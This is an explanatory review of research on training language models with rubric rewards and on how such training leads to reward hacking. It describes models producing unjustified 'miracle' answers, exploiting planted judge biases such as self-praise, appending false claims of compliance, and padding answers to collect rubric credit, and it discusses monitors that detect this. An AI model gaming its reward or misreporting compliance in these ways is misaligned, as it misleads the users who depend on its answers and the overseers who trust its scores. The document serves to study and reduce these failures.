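A list is more reliable when its writers already know which fault they want to remove. In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, but faulty reasoning sometimes leads to a right one. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Yuan, Mang and colleagues, 2025) examines such solutions from a model trained only on whether its final answers were right, and sorts their faults into six types. In one type, called Miracle Steps, the correct answer appears without a valid derivation. One solution reaches x = −827, and the next line gives the correct answer, x = 73.

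The model may remember some answers. When the researchers asked it for an answer with no working, the correct one was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems whose solutions had Miracle Steps, and for 63% of those whose solutions had other faults. Rewarding a correct final answer reinforces remembering it as much as working it out.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a 10-point rubric for each problem, which required explicit links between the steps but accepted any valid method. It then scored sample solutions, and a small model learned to reproduce those scores and served as the judge. The researchers trained one copy of a Qwen3 model on the judge's scores and another on final answers alone. The copy trained on the judge's scores produced 50 Miracle Steps, 71% fewer than the 175 from the copy trained on final answers.

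The rubric-trained model also solved more problems. On 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the researchers estimated how often at least one of 1,024 attempts would be both correct and soundly argued. The estimate rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. If only the final answer counts, the paper's figures imply a rise from about 58% to 84%. This second comparison doesn't depend on a rubric, but AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with 1,024 attempts could easily guess some of them.

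The 71% figure is only partly independent of the training. Gemini counted the faults with a separate prompt that described the six types but did not include the rubrics. It agreed with human annotators on 88% of solutions and was about equally accurate for both models, so it doesn't seem to have favored the rubric-trained one. But Gemini had also written the rubrics, guided by the same six types of fault, and scored the examples for the training judge.

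The count also leaves out every solution that got full marks from Gemini under the rubric. The researchers did this to study errors that the rubric could address, but it also excludes any Miracle Steps that the rubric missed. Such cases exist, since 17.6% of solutions with a perfect score from the training judge still had faulty reasoning. If training on the rubric led to more perfect scores, as one would expect, the true fall in Miracle Steps may be smaller than 71%.

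One type of fault, slips that didn't affect the final answer, rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer solutions with more steps to get wrong. That increase seems acceptable in exchange for fewer unjustified answers. It is less clear how much the rubrics contributed, because nobody trained a copy of the model on Gemini's ratings without rubrics. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from Gemini's own mathematical ability.

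### Experts compare research plans

The best independent test comes from Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to plan research projects in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. A language model extracted a research goal from each of a set of published papers, along with a list of features that a good plan should have. A second model cut each list to ten items. A frozen copy of the planning model, taken before training, judged the plans using the list, which the model being trained could not see. The judge credited an item only if the relevant part of the plan also met seven general guidelines, such as being specific and avoiding unnecessary cost.

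Plans became much longer in early experiments because a longer plan can touch on more rubric items, so the researchers penalized any plan over 750 words. The untrained model already kept to this limit more than 99% of the time.

Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 research goals. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes per comparison. They compared the plans before they saw the list and were told not to change their ratings afterwards. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons. When all three agreed, they preferred the trained model's plan 31 times and the untrained model's twice. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average rating rose from 7.3 to 7.9.

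| Question for the experts | Chose the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Which plan better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which proposes a sounder investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

This is strong evidence that training on a list can improve work in ways that experts recognize without the list. The evidence covers only machine learning, and nobody carried out the plans, so the answers about outcomes are predictions. For medicine and other sciences, Goel and colleagues report relative gains of 12% to 22%, but those come from three AI judges using the same kind of list as in training. One of the three usually preferred the untrained model's medical plans when it compared plans without a list.

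The guidelines included a check for unnecessary cost and effort, which covers the experts' complaint about feasibility, but the judge applied it badly. The judge rated the plans as more efficient as training went on, while a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, rated them as less efficient. The experts later reached the same conclusion as Claude 4 Sonnet.

After about 120 training steps, the training judge's overall score kept rising, but Claude's score, based on the same lists, no longer kept pace. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the weaker judge to score them too high. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100, so the experts never saw plans from later steps.

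## Why can optimization turn an omission into a failure?

A list that leaves something out can still work well for grading existing answers. Replies to the fever prompt that cover the listed points are probably also more reliable on unlisted ones, such as ibuprofen, because both depend on the same knowledge. Ranking the replies by the list then gives roughly the right order.

Training changes the answers to be ranked, and after many steps they may be unlike any the policy wrote early on. Early answers that did well on the listed qualities also tended to do well on the unlisted ones, but that may not be true of the new answers.

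*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as optimizing a proxy that correlates with the true goal under a starting policy, but getting a worse result on the true goal than that policy did. In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate in ordinary driving, but the trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. Average speed rose, but total commuting time increased enormously. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so this failure did not appear in data on ordinary driving.

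### Ten units of effort

A made-up example shows how an answer's checklist score and its quality can diverge. A policy can put up to ten units of effort into an answer. It puts x units into content that the list rewards and y units into accuracy, which the list doesn't mention.

true value = ln x + ln y

proxy score = x

The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly, so each extra unit of content or accuracy adds less than the one before. It also falls without limit as x or y approaches zero.

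| Content x | Accuracy y | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 9.99 | −2.30 |

In the first three rows, the score and the true value rise together because the policy puts more effort into both content and accuracy. At (5, 5) all of its effort is in use, so content can increase only if accuracy falls. Moving to (9, 1) nearly doubles the score but leaves the true value no higher than at (3, 3). The last 0.99 units of content reduce the true value by 4.5 units.

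The early rows match real gains from rubric training, such as experts preferring the resulting research plans without seeing the list. The length limit on those plans worked like the ten units of effort, since words used on listed items left less room for everything else. Real limits are less rigid, though, because a policy can learn to do more with the same number of words.

### The incomplete-proxy theorem

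*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In its model, a person cares about many attributes of the world, but a machine pursues a proxy objective that counts only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so the attributes can't all be high at once. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The machine keeps changing the world to raise the proxy, which either reaches its highest possible value or rises without limit.

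This process eventually pushes true utility below any given level if two conditions hold. The first is that, for every level of utility, the achievable states that are at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns, together with some technical assumptions, are enough to ensure the first condition. The second is that at least one unlisted attribute has a low enough minimum value.

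The ten-unit example can illustrate the proof. Among all answers with a true value of at least 2.20, (9, 1) has the highest proxy score, which is 9. (Compactness guarantees that there is a highest one.) Moving a little effort from accuracy to content raises the score above 9, so the new answer must be worth less than 2.20. A machine that maximizes the score will therefore end up below 2.20. The same argument works for any other level of true value, as long as accuracy can fall far enough.

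This holds however the machine optimizes and whichever attributes the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate it with a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and the community's well-being. When the proxy included only revenue and engagement, total utility rose at first and then fell. Whichever two attributes the proxy included, optimizing it eventually left the designers worse off than at the start.

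Optimization turns an omission into a failure only under demanding conditions. If accuracy in the example could never fall below 1, the worst result of maximizing content would be 2.20, which is disappointing but not disastrous. Omissions should therefore matter most when the unlisted quality can become very bad. For a reply about a baby's fever, leaving dose accuracy off the checklist should matter more than leaving off brevity, because a wrong dose could be fatal and the harm from wordiness is limited.

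Adding the missing attribute may not be enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that a proxy can rise with every attribute people care about and still lead to disaster, because it trades them off at the wrong rates. The theorem doesn't establish how common such proxies are.

### Workers paid for one task out of several

Economists had already studied a similar problem with people. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing skills, which the tests didn't measure. In the paper's model, a bonus affects both how hard people work and how they divide their attention.

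When an employer can measure only one of two tasks, the best bonus for that task depends on this difference:

value of the measured task − (value of the unmeasured task × effort displaced)

Both values are per unit of effort, and the last term is the effort each extra unit of measured work takes from the other task. Suppose an hour of test preparation is worth 1 and displaces half an hour of other teaching, which is worth 2 per hour. The lost teaching is also worth 1, so the difference is zero and the school should pay no bonus for test scores, even if it can measure them perfectly.

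In their home-repair example, a homeowner can easily check whether a contractor finishes on time, but not how much attention the contractor pays to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, the best contract in the model is a fixed payment with no bonus for punctuality, because a bonus would lead the contractor to put all effort into speed. This result assumes that people do some work without a bonus and are willing to divide it as the employer prefers.

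A policy has tendencies from earlier training, which may include accuracy. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the economic model to AI by assuming that a policy's behavior depends partly on the score and partly on what people want. They prove that the policy will put too little effort into unlisted qualities whenever the score has any influence, and they call reward hacking a "structural equilibrium".

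Some distortion is inevitable in this model, but it can be small. It is measured against an ideal division of effort, not against the policy before training. Suppose that in the ten-unit example the score and people's real wishes have equal influence, and the score values content as much as people do. The policy then chooses about (6.7, 3.3), which is worth 3.10, slightly below the best possible 3.22. If the score has 90% of the influence, the value falls to 2.11.

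### A measured rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the pattern in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its "gold" score as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices between pairs of answers and used the smaller models' scores as the proxy. They then raised the proxy score either with reinforcement learning or with best-of-n, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy model picks the one it scores highest.

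With both methods, the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-n, it followed this formula:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the selected answers have moved from the policy's usual ones. The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how fast the gain erodes. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gains eroded more slowly.

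Ordinary random error wouldn't explain the fall. If the proxy score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with higher scores would still improve true quality, though by less than the scores indicated. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the policy reaches answers unlike those used to train the reward model. They compare this with the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The experiment can't confirm that explanation, because it doesn't separate qualities that the reward model left out from those it measured badly. It also couldn't detect a fault that the gold model missed too.

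### Stopping in time

If quality rises before it falls, lighter optimization may keep most of the gain. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this by penalizing policies for straying too far from the starting policy. The table shows the true reward in four of their simulations, each on its own scale, where higher is better. The last column shows the best result from any type of penalty.

| Simulation | Starting policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty |
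|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |

The pandemic proxy clearly omits the political downsides of some decisions. In all four simulations, optimizing the proxy alone was harmful, but restrained optimization improved on the starting policy.

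These results show what is possible with a well-chosen penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues report the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, but developers can't measure true reward if they don't know what their list omits. The kind of penalty mattered too. In the insulin simulation, penalizing unusual doses didn't help, because slightly smaller doses could add up to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Penalizing unusual situations, including the glucose levels themselves, worked better.

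*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) estimates how far a model can safely be optimized against a learned reward model. In the paper's theory, the KL divergence up to which training remains useful grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons behind the reward model. The experiments ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase that only about doubles the logarithm. Rubrics have no equivalent formula yet.

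*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) extends the case for restraint to far more capable systems. In their model, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed, imperfect objective tends to cause a catastrophe, but limiting its capabilities by the right amount produces valuable results.

### Qualities that support each other

The argument is also weaker when work on listed items improves unlisted ones. For example, a policy penalized for recommending aspirin might learn to check the age limit for every medicine, including ibuprofen. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the displaced effort becomes negative, and the best bonus gets larger. Wang and Huang accept that such overlap reduces the distortion, but some distortion remains if an unlisted quality is only loosely connected to the listed ones.

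A positive correlation between proxy and true rewards doesn't rule out reward hacking. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) measured this correlation in four simulated environments. It was lower after training than early on but remained positive in all but one environment, and reward hacking still occurred. This may be because the correlation compares different runs of the same policy. In the ten-unit example, an answer at (9, 1) beats one at (8, 0.8) on both score and true value, but both are worth much less than one at (5, 5).

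### Updating the list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also ask whether a person can prevent the decline by changing the proxy during optimization. In the worst case, a person can't, because the machine could destroy a great deal of something the proxy omits for a tiny gain in something it includes before anyone reacted. The only safe choice then is to switch the machine off immediately.

The outlook is better if the machine is efficient, meaning it reduces unlisted attributes only as far as needed to increase the listed ones. The person can then list whichever attributes currently add the most value per unit of resources, and replace the list when that changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that true utility will improve as long as the machine moves slowly enough between updates.

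Suppose the policy in the ten-unit example starts at (1, 9). Content is scarce, so listing it improves the answer until the policy reaches (5, 5). At that point, both qualities matter equally, and a one-item list can't guarantee any further gain. If the policy went on to (6, 4), the person could list accuracy instead.

To update the list, someone has to know that accuracy is missing and notice when it starts to matter more than content. The fault-tree experiments suggest that people often don't notice what a list leaves out, so updating is most promising for faults that become visible before they do much harm.

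Some evidence comes from learned reward models. Gao and colleagues predicted that regularly updating the reward model would help, with a benefit proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds, so later rounds would add less. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four rounds with small models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). In each round, a larger reward model standing in for people compared answers from the latest policy, and the researchers trained a new proxy reward model. Training the proxy on comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. The harm from optimizing too far tended to shrink, but most methods gained little after the third round, and a small amount of harm remained after the fourth.

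Updating a rubric may be harder, because someone has to work out what made one answer better than another and write that down as a criterion. The model that stood in for people only had to pick the better of two answers.

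## What do models learn when the rubric leaves something out?

In their experiments with learned reward models, Gao and colleagues couldn't separate omissions from scoring errors. Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, separated the two by having strong judges grade a trained model's answers with the rubric and then without it.

### Two training judges and a panel

They trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in four runs. Two runs used about 12,500 medical prompts and two used about 19,800 science prompts, all with model-written rubrics. In each field, one run used a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and the other used a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Everything else was the same.

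A panel of three frontier models not used in the training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the answers. On answers from the untrained model, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of items in both fields. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Weak judges remain common because they cost much less to run.

### Credits that the panel rejects

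Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the items for which the policy had just started to earn credit. They calculated an exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited items that all three panel judges reject ÷ weight of all newly credited items

If a policy gains credit for items worth 20 points, and the whole panel rejects items worth 8 of those points, the exploitation rate is 40%.

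| Field | Weak judge, start to end of training | Strong judge, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% → 75% | 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel rejected about two-thirds of the new credit. Policies two and four times as large showed a similar rise, so the problem isn't limited to very small models.

Some of the rise may come from the judge's chance errors, which make up more of the new credit once a policy runs out of real improvements. But with the weak judge, the answers also got worse late in training. On HealthBench, whose physician-written criteria were not used in training, that policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 31.6% by step 450. Judge error therefore reduced the policy's gain on HealthBench but did not eliminate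 it.

The panel can be wrong too. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts per field, the panel members were no more accurate than the strong training judge. Some of the credits that the panel rejected in the strong judge's runs may therefore have been correct. The weak judge was less accurate than all of them, so the evidence against it is firmer.

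### Three ways to give too much credit

The researchers had a language model explain why the training judge was wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and sorted the explanations into three groups of roughly equal size. The examples in the table are made up.

| Judge error | Share of cases | Criterion | Answer that gets credit anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | Asks the baby's age and temperature | Asks only for the temperature |
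| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | Warns against giving aspirin | Recommends paracetamol without mentioning aspirin |
| Accepting the right topic instead of the exact claim | 29.4% | Says to call for urgent advice if a baby under 3 months has a temperature of 38°C or higher | Says that fever in young babies can be serious |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The grading instructions already required the judges to fail an item if any part of it was missing, so repeating that rule probably won't help much, but splitting a compound item in two might. Judging each item in a separate request helped the judges that Huynh and colleagues tested, but here it changed agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 percentage points.

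The effect of a grading error on training depends mostly on whether the policy can learn to trigger it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automated grading and found that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a policy can trigger at will may ruin it. In one experiment with arithmetic problems, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the policy ended up solving 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When a similar error occurred only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it.

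### Biases planted in a judge

Real judges have many biases, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one bias at a time. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus of 0.5 to the normal rubric score if an answer has a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise, or a certain format. Because they recorded the bonus separately, they could see when the policy began to exploit it.

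They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each of the four biases on medical prompts and on general instructions. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus while its normal score stalled or fell. This began between steps 68 and 478, depending on the run. In the other two runs, the feature may have been too rare for the model to discover.

Policies began exploiting a bias sooner if the feature already tended to appear in good answers. Early in the medical runs, blessings were about as common in good answers as in poor ones, and the policy began exploiting them at step 68. Self-praise was less common in good answers than in poor ones, and the policy didn't begin exploiting it until step 460. A likely reason is that training reinforces everything in a successful answer, including features that did nothing to make it good. The same pattern held for general instructions,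 though six runs is a small sample.

Self-praise hurt performance the most. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. With either of the other two biases that policies exploited in medicine, it still scored slightly higher than before training.

Even without an artificial bonus, policies can learn to add claims that their answers follow the instructions. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a policy trained with an existing rubric-based reward ended 133 of 541 answers with a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of these endings claimed that the answer complied with the instructions. The untrained model produced 10 such endings, one of which claimed compliance. The trained policy also failed 63% of the requirements about capital letters. Many of its failures came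 from the extra text, since a closing remark with normal capitals breaks a requirement to write the whole answer in lower case. Policies trained with other rewards in the same study rarely added such endings.

### Noticing in time

Wang and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could detect the exploitation from training logs. The agent saw the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The best version compared early answers with late ones and found the exploitation in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that looked at each step separately missed three of the six. Real training logs would be harder to read because they could contain several biases at once.

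Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They gave the policy the rubric and had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how likely the policy would be to write those same answers with and without the rubric in view:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

The gap is normally negative, and it moves toward zero as the policy learns to write the kind of answer it would write if it could see the rubric. Those answers are hard to match, since even the untrained model scored 0.75 out of 1 on medical prompts when it could see the rubric, about twice the best score the policy trained with the weak judge reached without seeing it.

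Within each run, the gap closely followed the panel's rubric score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. In the runs with the weak judge, the gap was closest to zero partway through training, within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. The training judge's score kept rising almost to the end, so it gave no reason to stop training earlier.

However, the gap only measures how close the policy is to answers written for the rubric, so it can't show that the rubric left something out. In the medical run with the strong judge, both the gap and the panel's rubric score kept improving to the end of training, so a developer watching either one would have thought training was going well.

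### Better with the rubric, worse without it

The panel then compared the final policy from that run with the untrained model on 500 medical prompts. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

The table shows the panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7. The last column shows the same comparison repeated on HealthBench prompts.

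| Quality | Before training | After training | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The policy had learned to cover more of the rubric's criteria, but the judges rated the answers worse overall. The effect was much weaker on HealthBench, where the untrained model won about 57% of the comparisons that had a clear winner.

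A stronger judge still reduced the loss in quality. In ratings by GPT-5.4 alone, overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one. But even the best of the four policies, trained on science with the strong judge, won only 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained model.

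A second team got similar results with the same starting model and comparison instructions but a different training judge. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that a policy trained on the usual rubric score won only 3.1% of medical comparisons with the untrained model, and 38.6% in science. Its medical answers averaged 9,195 characters. When a user asked whether allergies cause coughing, the policy repeatedly answered, signed off as "Qwen", and started again. The rubric gave credit for covering a point but had little to discourage repetition.

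### What to include and what to avoid

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the problem is what rubrics tend to reward. In a sample of 12,956 items, presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. Their absence criteria include items that require the judge to check whether the answer is correct. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers such as advice to see a doctor, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer without improving the rest of it.

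HealthBench is less lopsided, with 76.1% of its weight on presence criteria and 22.5% on absence criteria. That may be one reason the decline was smaller there.

Rubric writers have good reason to concentrate on what an answer should contain, because the question largely determines it. For the fever prompt, a physician could list the main points in a few minutes. Listing everything that could go wrong is much harder. There is one correct temperature at which to call for urgent advice, but an answer could give many wrong ones. It could also give the wrong dose or omit an age limit for any medicine, or include an irrelevant paragraph on any topic.

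A general item such as "The answer contains no medically incorrect statements" covers all false claims, but the judge may apply it incorrectly. A yes-or-no item also deducts the same number of points for one false claim as for ten.

The evidence that this imbalance caused the decline is only correlational. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt from different stages of training, answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The number of absence criteria met was unrelated to length. But the share of claims that were false hardly varied with the number of presence criteria met, so the longer answers may have contained more errors simply because they made more claims. A parent could still act on one of those errors.

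Ryu and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by giving absence criteria more weight. The trained policy's win rate in medicine rose only from 3.1% to 8.5%. Shifting the weights is therefore not enough, perhaps because the lists contain few absence criteria. When they instead added two general items, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct, the win rate rose to 4.3%. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to adding up the items, while *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides random criteria during training, which is meant to make a list harder to exploit.

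Mahmoud and colleagues had the budget for only one training run per setting, so they can't say how much the results would vary across repeated runs. But all four runs gave results in the same direction, as did the second team's.

### Do the judges just prefer shorter answers?

In the second comparison, Mahmoud and colleagues gave the panel instructions but no rubric. They asked it to rate conciseness along with the other four qualities before giving an overall score, and told it to score a long list with several errors lower than a shorter answer that is fully accurate. The preference for the untrained model therefore comes partly from the researchers' own idea of a good answer. That idea is sensible, but some physicians might care more about completeness.

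Judges don't seem to generally prefer short answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested model judges in several languages on pairs of answers that people had rated as equally good. When the judge did pick a winner, it chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

A result from Ryu and colleagues is more relevant because their judge had the same instructions as the panel. They trained another policy with a reward that also penalized false or unnecessary sentences. Its answers were about 45% longer than the untrained model's (3,533 characters against 2,432), but it won 68.0% of the comparisons. So length alone doesn't make an answer lose under these instructions.

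It is still unclear how much of the penalty for a 9,000-character answer is for its length and how much is for its content. Ryu and colleagues tried different judging instructions on their improved policies, but not on the policy trained with the usual rubric score. Neither team asked physicians to compare the answers, which would be the most convincing test.

### Correcting scores for length

Length also affects scores when nobody is training on the rubric. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) notes that longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria on HealthBench, even if the extra text makes them less useful. OpenAI ran several models at different levels of verbosity, measured how the score rose with length, and now subtracts that effect:

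adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (characters − 2,000) ÷ 500

An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, while a shorter one gains points. The adjustment changes the order of OpenAI's own models considerably.

| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
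| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score and the lowest adjusted one, which shows that a ranking based on a rubric can depend heavily on how much each model writes. OpenAI doesn't say why GPT-5.1's answers were long, so these scores don't show that training on rubrics was the cause.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found an effect similar in size to HealthBench's, with a gain of 5.8 points per 1,000 characters on a 100-point scale, compared with 6.0. Other developers have also begun to adjust for the effect. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, gives both raw and adjusted scores.

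*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) concludes that longer answers score well when they cover more of the criteria, so judges may not be rewarding length itself. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, but one family of models wrote answers 2.3 times as long as another's and got almost the same average score (0.868 against 0.875). If the paper is right, a length penalty is a crude correction, because it takes points from a long answer that needed the space and adds points to a short one that gives the wrong dose.

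A length penalty can also become a target. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system made up of several AI agents. Its developers knew that HealthBench Professional penalizes answers over 2,000 characters. They told the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000, and its average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. They chose that range by looking at which lengths scored best, though readers may well be better off with the shorter answers.

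Training on a rubric sometimes makes answers shorter. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a model on expert-written lists of about seven items each, and its answers became 33% shorter while the number with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), medical answers shrank from an average of 683 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 364 after training on rubrics. The paper cautions that shorter answers don't rule out other shortcuts. A reply about a baby's fever, for example, could be shorter because it leaves out the age limit for ibuprofen.

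## Does it matter how the items are added up?

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that rubric training makes answers worse because the rubrics leave too much out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, instead attributes the problem to how the criteria are added up. Most rubric training uses additive scoring, which sums the weights of the criteria an answer meets. Each criterion adds a fixed amount however hard it is to meet, so a policy can miss the one decision that matters and make up the points with easy items.

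### Making up the points

Suppose someone adds three easy items to the made-up fever list, each worth 3 points: suggesting fluids, rest and a comfortable room temperature. The total weight is now 39. A short reply tells the parent when to call for urgent medical advice, asks the baby's age and temperature, and doesn't recommend aspirin, but gives no advice on comfort. A long reply never mentions urgent advice but does everything else on the list.

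Conjunctive scoring gives credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them. Here, the first three criteria could form a safety group worth 24 points, and the five comfort criteria could form a group worth 15.

| Reply | Additive score | Conjunctive score |
|---|---|---|
| Short, with urgent advice | 24/39 = 0.62 | 24/39 = 0.62 |
| Long, without urgent advice | 29/39 = 0.74 | 15/39 = 0.38 |

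The better reply now wins, but only because this grouping suits the case. If the aspirin item were grouped with the comfort items, as advice about care at home, the long reply would win again, by 0.59 to 0.41.

Sometimes the weights are wrong. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) gives the example of a memo recommending whether to freeze a piece of software. A bad rubric gives 5 points each for the filename, a statistic and clear headings, and 1 point for the right recommendation. A memo without the recommendation can still get 15 out of 16.

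Better weights would fix that rubric for grading, but they may not be enough in training. *GDPO* (2026) rewarded models for solving mathematics problems and for keeping their solutions short. Keeping solutions short was easier, and one model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps while its accuracy dropped. Giving accuracy more weight didn't reliably change what the model prioritized. Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better.

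### When an item pays

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* works out how much the expected reward rises as a policy becomes more likely to meet a given item. If the policy meets each item independently of the others, the rates are:

additive: item's weight ÷ total weight

conjunctive: (group's weight ÷ total weight) × probability of meeting all the other items in the group

Under additive scoring, the rate for the item about fluids is always 3/39, or 0.08. Under conjunctive scoring, if the policy meets each of the other four comfort items half the time, the rate is 15/39 × 0.5⁴, or 0.02. If it meets each of them 90% of the time, the rate is 0.25, about three times the additive rate. Under conjunctive scoring, an isolated easy item therefore adds little reward, but the last item in a nearly complete group adds a lot, even if that item is trivial.

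### Higher coverage, worse decisions

The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with additive scoring, then graded its answers on two sets of HealthBench criteria that it hadn't used in training. The paper calls the score on the criteria written for individual conversations "rubric coverage". It calls the score on the physicians' consensus criteria "appropriateness", which measures whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, for example by making an emergency referral clear.

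Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the training was repeated, appropriateness fell mostly in the first 50 of 300 steps. The trained policy wrote 10,890 characters in answer to "My baby has a fever" and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that prompt. In another case, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

The measured size of the fall varies by judge, from 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the main judge, to 19 with GPT-5.6-luna and 8 with a judge from the same family as the training judge. Overall, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians almost as well as physicians agree with one another, but its agreement is noticeably lower on criteria about complex responses. The evidence for a fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for its size.

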